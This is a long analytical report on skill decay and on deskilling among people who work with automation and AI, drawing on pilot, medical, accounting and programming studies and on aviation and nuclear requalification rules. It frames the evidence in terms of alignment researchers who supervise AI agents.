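Cognitive skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. Across all retention intervals, Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, and 0.75 on physical tasks, which depend on strength or coordination. Wang also found greater decay on tasks with greater cognitive demands. These findings are discouraging for research, which is almost entirely cognitive.

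Other features of research suggest the opposite. Psychologists distinguish closed-looped tasks, which have a fixed sequence and a clear end, from open-looped tasks, in which people keep adjusting to changing conditions. A pilot's preflight checks are closed-looped, while steering and problem solving are open-looped. Most earlier studies had found that people retain open-looped skills better, perhaps because each attempt involves a lot of repetition. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse (a loss of 1.04 for open-looped tasks and 0.71 for closed-looped ones), but they suspected this was because most of the open-looped tasks in their sample were also cognitive. Wang's results fit the older view, with losses of 0.30 for open-looped tasks and 0.44 for closed-looped ones.

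Complex skills may also last longer than simple ones. In Wang's data, tasks with many steps showed a loss of 0.26 and tasks with few steps a loss of 0.50. Learners may have to think harder about a complex task, and so learn it more thoroughly. But the pattern reversed for tasks that were complex because people had to coordinate and time their actions closely. Tatel found a similar overall advantage for complex movement skills, though much of it was not statistically significant. The real-world tasks in that data set were also the more complex ones, so either feature could explain the result.

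How well people learned the skill originally should matter a great deal. Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching a criterion, such as one error-free attempt. Someone who needs ten attempts to reach it and then does five more has done 50% overlearning. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell, Willis and Copper found that overlearning improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but only 30 of their 178 data points included any information about overlearning. They also question the concept, because people keep learning after their first error-free attempt, so overlearning looks much like ordinary learning that the test no longer detects.

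The largest difference in the analysis was between people tested in the same place and with the same procedure as in training, whose average loss was 0.94, and people tested after something had changed, whose average loss was 2.07. The second group had only four data points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but it is worrying for alignment research, where conditions rarely stay the same. Someone who returns to experiments after a year will probably find new models, new software libraries and new kinds of failure. Part of what looks like forgetting would then be due to changes in the field, and a refresher that only restored old habits would not fix it.

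### Airline pilots flying by hand

Few studies have tested experienced professionals on skills that a machine has taken over. The best-known, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. A second pilot sat beside each of them and carried out routine tasks on request, but did not give advice or point out problems.

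To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots fly an arrival, an approach to landing and a missed approach (in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away) with different amounts of automation. At the lowest level, the pilots had no autopilot and no flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to move the controls. To test cognitive skills, the researchers had the pilots navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route. They also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, and then caused three failures.

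The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off, yet in 48 cases during the arrival, the group strayed from the assigned course once, from the assigned altitude five times and from the assigned speed seven times. These figures were not significantly worse than with the autopilot on. Casner and colleagues called what they saw "rustiness".

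Navigation was much worse, and none of the pilots had been practising it without the computer. Nearly all could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four of the 16 did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Four pilots did not begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

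Pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 instrument failures. But when the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots did not check it against the other cockpit altimeters, and all five went off their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who had checked. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half of the pilots set off the warning four times or more. A reviewer of AI research could fail in much the same way, by noticing that a result looks odd and approving it without running the obvious check.

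These pilots were still flying, and had spent hundreds of hours in the past year supervising the same navigation they now did badly. Supervising a task evidently does not always preserve the ability to do it. Casner and colleagues think keeping the skill depends on whether pilots follow along while supervising. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings.

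The correlation could also arise because pilots whose minds wander make more mistakes on the day, without having lost any skill. A larger gap in the evidence is that the study had no scores from when these pilots were newly trained, and no comparison group that still navigated without the computer. All 16 said they had received considerable training in radio navigation, so decay is a reasonable explanation of their errors, but the study did not measure it directly.

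An older experiment fills part of this gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency on instruments, had them stop flying for four months, then retested them. According to Casner and colleagues' summary, the pilots' control of the aircraft was surprisingly resistant to forgetting, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that cognitive skills in a complex job fade before physical ones. The rate for experienced people remains unknown, since one study used a four-month break and the other had no measured break.

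### Doctors and soldiers after long gaps

Medicine has more natural experiments, because doctors may learn an emergency procedure and then go years without a patient who needs it. Tatel describes several. In one, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first being certified. In another, surgical trainees and their supervisors felt that the trainees had become less proficient at complex technical skills after a period of full-time research. Military doctors returning from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had seldom performed while away.

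Only the first of these tested performance, and its subjects were students who had probably never used the skill on a patient, so it is better evidence of how long learning from a short course lasts than of how experts decline. The other two rely on people's impressions, which may exaggerate the loss if returning doctors are merely nervous, or understate it if the doctors don't know what they have forgotten.

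Some medical skills last much longer. Boet and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* (2011) that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session in a high-fidelity simulator. A lab would therefore be unwise to base its practice interval on any one medical study.

The military research is older and began because armies have to know how much retraining reservists need before they can serve. Henik and colleagues (1999) found that procedural knowledge of tasks such as operating a gunner's position in a tank declined without practice, and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it. Anyone who lets a skill lapse may therefore be unable to recover it with an afternoon's training.

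### How quickly a lost skill comes back

A test straight after a break measures what people can do cold. It doesn't measure how long they would take to recover, which can be much less time than they took to learn. Psychologists call the difference savings:

savings = (time to learn originally − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn originally

The early evidence comes from researchers who experimented on themselves. As Tatel recounts, Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. If the 11 days brought him back to his old level, his savings were (50 − 11) ÷ 50, or 78%. Another experimenter learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested himself 25 and 50 years later, the last time when he was over 80. In these studies, people lost some skill but relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Typing is a simple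 skill and the studies had one or two subjects each, so we can't use them to predict the savings for a skill like experimental design.

Savings matter because they determine how much upkeep a skill needs. Two skills could have the same decay curve, each falling by a standard deviation in a year, yet one might come back after three days of practice and the other after three months. A lab could let the first lapse and set aside three days for practice before anyone needs it. It would have to maintain the second continuously or accept a long period of poor work whenever somebody takes it up again.

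This reasoning works best when people know in advance that they will need the skill. A researcher who returns to running experiments can spend the first week readjusting, but a reviewer looking at a flawed result needs to spot the flaw right then. Tatel makes the same point about CPR. A rusty cyclist can wobble for a minute without harm, but a patient may not survive a rescuer's first few poor compressions.

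Relearning also depends on feedback. Someone relearning to type sees every wrong letter, but a reviewer who misses an error usually doesn't find out, so reviewing alone may not bring the skill back. Researchers might relearn debugging much faster than they first learned it, because they can quickly see when a program is broken. That would not imply the same for judging whether a benchmark measures what it should.

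### What slows the loss

In Tatel's data, accuracy declined more slowly when people had a few chances to perform the skill during the break. Their monthly loss was smaller by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with an average loss of 0.08. There was no clear benefit for speed. Most of these studies did not randomly assign people to have such chances, and those who sought out practice may have been more motivated or more skilled to begin with. The result still suggests that a small amount of practice could prevent much of the loss in accuracy.

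The kind of practice also matters. Research on memory has found that trying to recall something preserves it better than rereading it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later the rereaders recalled more, 81% against 75%. A week later the rereaders recalled 42%, while the students who had tested themselves recalled 56%. Rereading felt effective because its benefit was immediate. The closest equivalent in a lab might be for a researcher to write down what could be wrong with an experiment before seeing an agent's list of limitations.

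Spreading practice out helps too. Cepeda and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, gave them one review session after a gap, and tested them up to a year after the review. The best gap depended on how long people had to remember the facts. For a test a week later, it was about 20 to 40% of the delay, or one to three days. For a test a year later, it was 5 to 10%, or roughly three to five weeks. The study covered only facts and a single review, so these numbers can't set a timetable for practising research. They do suggest that a lab with ten practice days a year should probably not put them all in the same fortnight.

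People can also rehearse skills in their heads. According to a meta-analysis that Arthur and colleagues cite, mental practice works for both physical and cognitive tasks, and better for cognitive ones. A researcher without the computing time to repeat a failed run could think through how they would debug it. But they would need to know enough to imagine the failure correctly, and they would get no practice with failures they hadn't thought of.

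Practice can also be too predictable. Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases rather than how to work out an unfamiliar one. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

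### What carries over to research skill

Nobody appears to have studied how well scientists or programmers retain their skills after a break. The closest studies are of surgeons who took time away to do research, and those studies measured surgical skill rather than research skill. Any estimate for alignment researchers therefore has to come from people who differ from them in at least three ways.

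The most important difference between participants in decay studies and senior researchers is how well they knew the skill. A typical participant trains for hours or days, often only until the first success, whereas a senior researcher may have debugged experiments for ten years. That experience probably protects against skill loss. In a study by Bahrick (1979), people with earlier training retained more in the long run than people without it, even though both groups had reached the same level by the end of the new training. So if a newcomer and an experienced researcher do equally well on a test today, the newcomer will probably need more practice to maintain the skill.

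Research is also much broader than the tasks in these studies. A person who forgets one step in assembling a machine gun fails the test, but a researcher who forgets how to use a plotting library can look it up in ten minutes. Finally, reviewers keep using some of their skills, since they still read results, question them and sometimes look at code. That should slow the decay, though the 747 pilots show that years of supervising can leave serious gaps.

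The evidence may apply more directly to statistics than to other parts of research. Choosing and carrying out a standard test depends partly on remembering facts and fixed steps, which people tend to forget quickly but can often relearn quickly. A reviewer who hasn't calculated a confidence interval for a year has probably forgotten some details, and an afternoon with a textbook may be enough to relearn them. Recognising that a dataset violates a test's assumptions is less procedural, and none of these studies measured anything similar.

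Debugging resembles the pilots' response to failed instruments, since both involve noticing an anomaly, checking it against an independent source and working out the cause. The results suggest that the checking may fail even in people who still notice the anomaly. But the pilots had to act within seconds or minutes while flying. A researcher can usually take a day, ask a colleague and try again, so the same loss of skill would do less damage.

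The evidence on how fast skill at experimental design fades is thinner and mixed. The skill may last because designing an experiment is complex and open-ended, or it may fade quickly because the work is highly cognitive. No study in these meta-analyses seems to involve a task as varied as experimental design, which includes choosing controls, predicting how a result could mislead and deciding what would change one's mind. Estimates such as "half of the gain in six and a half months" come from studies of movement skills, so they are a poor basis for scheduling practice in experimental design.

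Decay research offers almost no evidence on how quickly people lose research taste, the ability to judge which problems matter. Measuring the loss of a skill requires a criterion that people can reach and a test they can retake, and there is no agreed test of research taste. A person's taste could also get worse without any forgetting if the field changes and they keep judging it by the problems of two years ago. Practising old exercises would not help with that, but working on current problems might. It would be hard to tell, though, whether the benefit came from doing the experiments or from keeping up with the field.

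## What does working with AI do to the skills of experts and learners?

Most studies of skill decay test people who have stopped doing a task altogether, but researchers who supervise AI agents still do part of the work. A handful of studies are more relevant because they followed doctors, accountants and programmers who worked with AI or other automation and then had to do without it, but their results conflict.

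### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Suppose two researchers both fail to find out why a training run produces misleading scores. One used to find such faults routinely but has left them to agents for three years. This is deskilling, and a few days of practice may bring the skill back. The other joined after agents had taken over the debugging and never learned to do it, so there is no earlier skill to recover. This is called never-skilling.

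A regime that suits the veteran could therefore fail the newcomer. An afternoon alone with a broken experiment exercises what the veteran knows but may leave the newcomer stuck. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) also describe mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like a sound one, in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training. They cite an experiment in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation. Practising alone would not correct a flawed skill of this kind and might entrench it.

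Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, told Communications of the ACM for its article *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, while junior engineers lose the chance to learn by working alongside senior ones.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a larger trial, the centres used the AI only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the doctors' unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to allow time for the doctors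 to get used to the system.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before they began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4%. Only four of the doctors improved. The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

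But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, the doctors may have seen different patients. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in only 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of older ones. The age difference probably explains little, because if the share of older patients fell by five percentage points, the detection rate would fall by only about one. The later group also included more men, which would raise the detection rate because men have more adenomas. After adjusting for age, sex and whether patients had alarm symptoms, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They could not adjust for everything, though, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown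 for over a third of patients.

Workload is harder to rule out. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

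Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, less often than they had without help before the AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either the AI only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' performance, or something else, such as workload, was lowering detection on all days.

The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. This could be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. If the doctors were missing more growths, the additional ones may have been mainly less dangerous.

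### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor who relaxes because a machine usually marks the polyps may still be able to find them.

The timing favours this explanation. These doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they never had a long break in which to forget anything. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to rule out an unrelated drift in ability, but it counts equally against AI having eroded that ability so quickly.

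Other experiments are also consistent with a change in attention. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. However, the reduced eye movement was observed while the AI was on, so it doesn't show whether the habit persists once the AI is off.

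In a letter to the journal about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to making sure they have seen the whole bowel lining. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

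Lost skill and reduced effort have different remedies, so it matters to a laboratory which one is the cause. Practice can restore a lost skill. But a researcher who skims results because an agent usually catches the bugs may need fewer results to review, or clearer responsibility for what gets through. More practice would help only if it also made them read more carefully.

### What happened when doctors gave up the AI

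*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and the total was 5,013. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

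The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. The three who had started with the lowest rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the group's final rate was almost the same as at the start. AI helped these doctors while they used it, but there was no clear evidence that it had taught them anything lasting or made them worse.

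This doesn't refute the Polish result. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

There are other ways to reconcile the two studies. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed the same decline if the Polish doctors were missing mainly small growths. Nor do the Norwegian results rule out a modest loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could have been from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. At the lower end, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to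 about 23%.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, looked at a situation more like the Polish one. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it found that doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after they began using it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, treats this as reassuring. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over the study's three years, and that improvement could hide some harm from AI. In colonoscopy, a lasting loss of skill now looks less likely than it did in 2025, but a temporary drop in unaided performance remains possible.

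### Accountants who had to work by hand again

The clearest account of lost skill in office work involves older automation, not AI. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services firm with nearly 1,000 employees. For over a decade, its accountants had used a program that handled fixed assets, such as equipment, and calculated how much value they lost each year. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked this automation, so the accountants had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet.

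The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, including two at the company that made the original program. They concluded that the accountants had lost some of their expertise during the automated years, when nobody had needed to notice the loss, and now had to relearn complex procedures. The people doing the work felt unsure of it and thought mistakes were likely.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller analysis of the firm, describes how this can build up. As people rely more on a system, they become complacent. They pay less attention to what it does, do less to maintain their own competence and check its output less carefully. Their skills then erode, often without them or their managers noticing. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

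This is good evidence that people can supervise a process for years and end up unable to carry it out confidently, but weaker evidence of how much they forgot. Nobody had tested the accountants before the automation, and in the first round of interviews only three people, two of whom worked directly on fixed assets, mentioned the discontinued program. Annoyance at the extra work may also have affected what they said. The program was in use for so long that some of the difficulty could have been never-skilling among people who joined after it arrived.

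Earlier research on business software is mixed too. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who used decision aids lost knowledge. They also cite one study in which company-wide planning software caused no deskilling, and another in which employees made up for knowing less about the task by knowing more about the software. Alignment researchers may similarly get better at directing agents as they get worse at running experiments. The gain outweighs the loss until they have to judge something the agents got wrong.

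### Experienced programmers as learners

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial on learning. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. All could search the web and read instructions, and half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

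The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill that people checking an AI's code need most. The likely reason is that the programmers without AI had more errors to deal with. The median programmer without AI ran into three, compared with one in the AI group, and many of these errors forced people to understand how Trio works.

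Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
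| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked good questions may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with.

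This trial measured a failure to acquire a skill, not the loss of one. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, but they were new to Trio. The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library at work. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to finish quickly, which gave them little reason to learn more than they needed.

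### Whether people understand the code they produced with AI

Two later experiments tested people on their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with agents produced better games but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it behaved.

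All the students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used agents did slightly better, but they started from more complete games. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first version, the students who had used agents did worse. This adjusted comparison is less reliable than the original one, because the quality of the first version depended partly on having the agent.

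Using the agents, students who knew little about web programming submitted games about as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their code less well. A manager who looked only at finished work would have trouble telling which newcomers were learning.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, came closer to testing review. Their 35 participants, from undergraduates to professional developers, wrote one short piece of code themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The experimenter then planted errors in both for them to find. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written without the chatbot, and finished the search 20% faster. Comprehension was significantly worse among people who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task.

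Oertel and colleagues cite a smaller study, with 21 participants, that found no major difference in understanding between people with and without AI. In another, 15 participants completed more of their work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but understood the codebase no better. Those who frequently checked the AI's output tended to understand more. Shen and Tamkin cite research on writing and data analysis in which people did better with AI but did not keep the improvement when they later worked alone. This does not mean that using AI made them worse than they were before.

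Effort may also matter. Neither Balepur and colleagues nor Oertel and colleagues told participants that they would face a test of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite earlier memory experiments in which people who relied on a device to store information did worse on a surprise test. When people knew about the test in advance, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the device. If the same is true of research, people who expect to explain or defend an agent's experiment may learn considerably more from it than people who only expect to approve it.

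### Research staff who still supervise every day

The accountants are the closest match for a reviewer who approves results but never produces any. Working with the program's output for years did not preserve their ability to do the calculations. But much of what they lost was procedural knowledge, such as how to write off an asset, whereas research staff also interpret results, which exercises some of the judgement they need. No trial described here tested whether people keep that judgement, including the ability to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

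The Polish doctors are closer to researchers who alternate between working with agents and working alone. After the AI arrived, they did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, which is far more unaided practice than most laboratories could make time for. If AI caused their decline, setting aside hours for unaided work doesn't guarantee that people will use them attentively. But the cause may have been workload or chance, in which case we can learn little from the study about how much practice anyone needs. Looking for polyps is also a quick visual task, so it is a poor comparison for interpreting experiments.

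The programming trials probably apply most directly when researchers encounter something new. A researcher with ten years' experience who works with a new training method only through agents is much like the programmers who learned Trio with AI. Because the field changes so quickly, never-skilling could affect senior staff as well as newcomers, and refreshing old skills would not prevent it.

A lab could check whether its reviewers have lost skill or are making less effort by giving them comparable flawed results, first in the ordinary review queue and then with a warning that something is wrong. A warning makes the flaw easier for anyone to find, so the lab would need to compare the reviewers with colleagues who still run experiments. If the reviewers do as well as those colleagues when warned but worse than them in the ordinary queue, the problem is more likely to be effort than skill.

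## How do airlines and nuclear plants keep operators in practice?

US regulations require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to practise and pass tests on a fixed schedule, whether or not their skills show signs of fading. Those who fall behind must stop doing the job until they have caught up. Pilots' and operators' work resembles supervising AI research in that automation does much of it on a normal day and people have to recognise when something has gone wrong. The rules are public and detailed, but there is much less evidence on how well they preserve the skills needed in an emergency.

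### An airline pilot's obligations

An airline pilot's most frequent obligation is to keep flying. Under *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, pilots may serve on a flight only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Landings in an approved simulator count.

Pilots who miss the target must make three take-offs and landings observed by a check pilot, a colleague who tests other pilots. One take-off must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach flown to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is fit to return. Regaining the qualification is therefore harder than keeping it, which requires only three ordinary landings.

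This rule counts take-offs and landings, not time spent flying by hand, so a pilot can satisfy it while leaving nearly everything in between to the autopilot.

Pilots must also pass regular tests. According to LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, a copy of the rule on proficiency checks, a captain must have passed a check in the past 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly. They must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course in the past six months. First officers have longer intervals. The check covers a set list of manoeuvres, such as continuing a take-off after an engine fails. Pilots who fail the check may not serve on airline flights until they pass. Many large US airlines instead follow the Advanced Qualification Program, in which the airline builds a schedule and tests from an analysis of its pilots' tasks, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves them.

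Some manoeuvres are too dangerous to practise in a real airliner. For these, the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* requires "extended envelope training", which takes pilots to the edge of the speeds and angles at which airliners normally fly, and beyond. Every 24 months, each pilot must fly by hand in a high-grade simulator at very low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival. They must also recover from an upset, in which the aircraft has pitched or rolled far from its normal position, and from a full stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Every 36 months, they must practise recovering from a bounced landing. An airline that cannot get enough simulator time may ask the FAA to approve another method for up to 12 months at a time.

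### The accidents behind the advice to fly by hand

Two crashes in 2009 show why regulators wanted this practice. In February, the crew of a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo let their speed drop until the stall warning went off. The captain pulled the nose up instead of pushing it down, and the crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board found that standard training, which stopped at the approach to a stall, had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected one. In June, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew put it into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people on board died.

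In November 2013, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* made stall and upset recovery training compulsory. It also added two hours of classroom training to initial courses and 30 minutes to recurrent ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety nonprofit.

Simulator sessions every two years can't replace everyday practice. The FAA had addressed this problem in January 2013, when its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (SAFO 13002) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights and suggested practising when the workload was low. The agency had analysed data from normal flights, incidents and accidents and found "an increase in manual handling errors", according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. That July, three passengers died when an Asiana Airlines jet hit a seawall at San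 Francisco in clear weather. Its crew had wrongly assumed that the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed.

In a second alert in May 2017, the FAA advised crews to judge for themselves when hand-flying is safe by weighing the threats and likely errors on that flight (Werfelman, *Maintaining Manual Skills*, 2017). It also asked airlines to include this advice in their operating policies, ground training and proficiency checks. The FAA published the fullest version in its advisory circular AC 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and to practise with different combinations of automation switched off.

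Airlines do not have to follow any of this advice. Some European airlines have required full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others have encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height, according to a bulletin from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, an intergovernmental group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight. At five minutes a flight, a pilot who makes 200 flights a year and shares the hand-flying equally with a colleague would get a little over eight hours of practice a year, nearly all of it around take-off and landing.

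### A reactor operator's obligations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work the controls of US reactors. A licence lasts six years and is valid for only one facility. The eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* requires an operator at a power plant to do the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep the licence active. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job.

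Operators who fall short must work 40 hours on shift in the position they are returning to, under the direction of a colleague with an active licence. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the shift handovers. A plant representative then certifies that the operator's qualifications are up to date.

Most shifts involve watching a reactor that is running normally, so they keep operators familiar with the plant but give them little practice with emergencies. Operators get that practice through requalification, a programme of lectures, practical training and tests that lasts no more than two years and then starts again. They must pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. The regulations in the eCFR list 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions to practise. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including start-ups, loss of coolant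 and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including control rods that will not move and a faulty automatic control system. The regulations also allow the NRC to approve a different programme if the plant has developed it from a systematic analysis of the operators' work.

Crews usually go through this training together. Many US plants employ five or six crews so that one can spend a week in the classroom and simulator while the rest cover the shifts. With six crews, each can train for eight or nine weeks a year. Crews therefore don't have to wait for a quiet week to practise, whereas alignment researchers who are asked to practise when they have time do.

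The simulator has to match the operators' own plant. A plant-referenced simulator models the systems operators use in that plant's control room, including the consoles. The eCFR's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* requires it to respond to operators' actions as the real plant would, in normal conditions and in accidents. If licence applicants use it to gain experience controlling the reactor, its physics must also reflect the fuel most recently loaded into the plant. The owner must test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies.

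Some of these rules may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that would make licensing control-room staff more flexible (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### What Three Mile Island changed

Much of this system grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the reactor's cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

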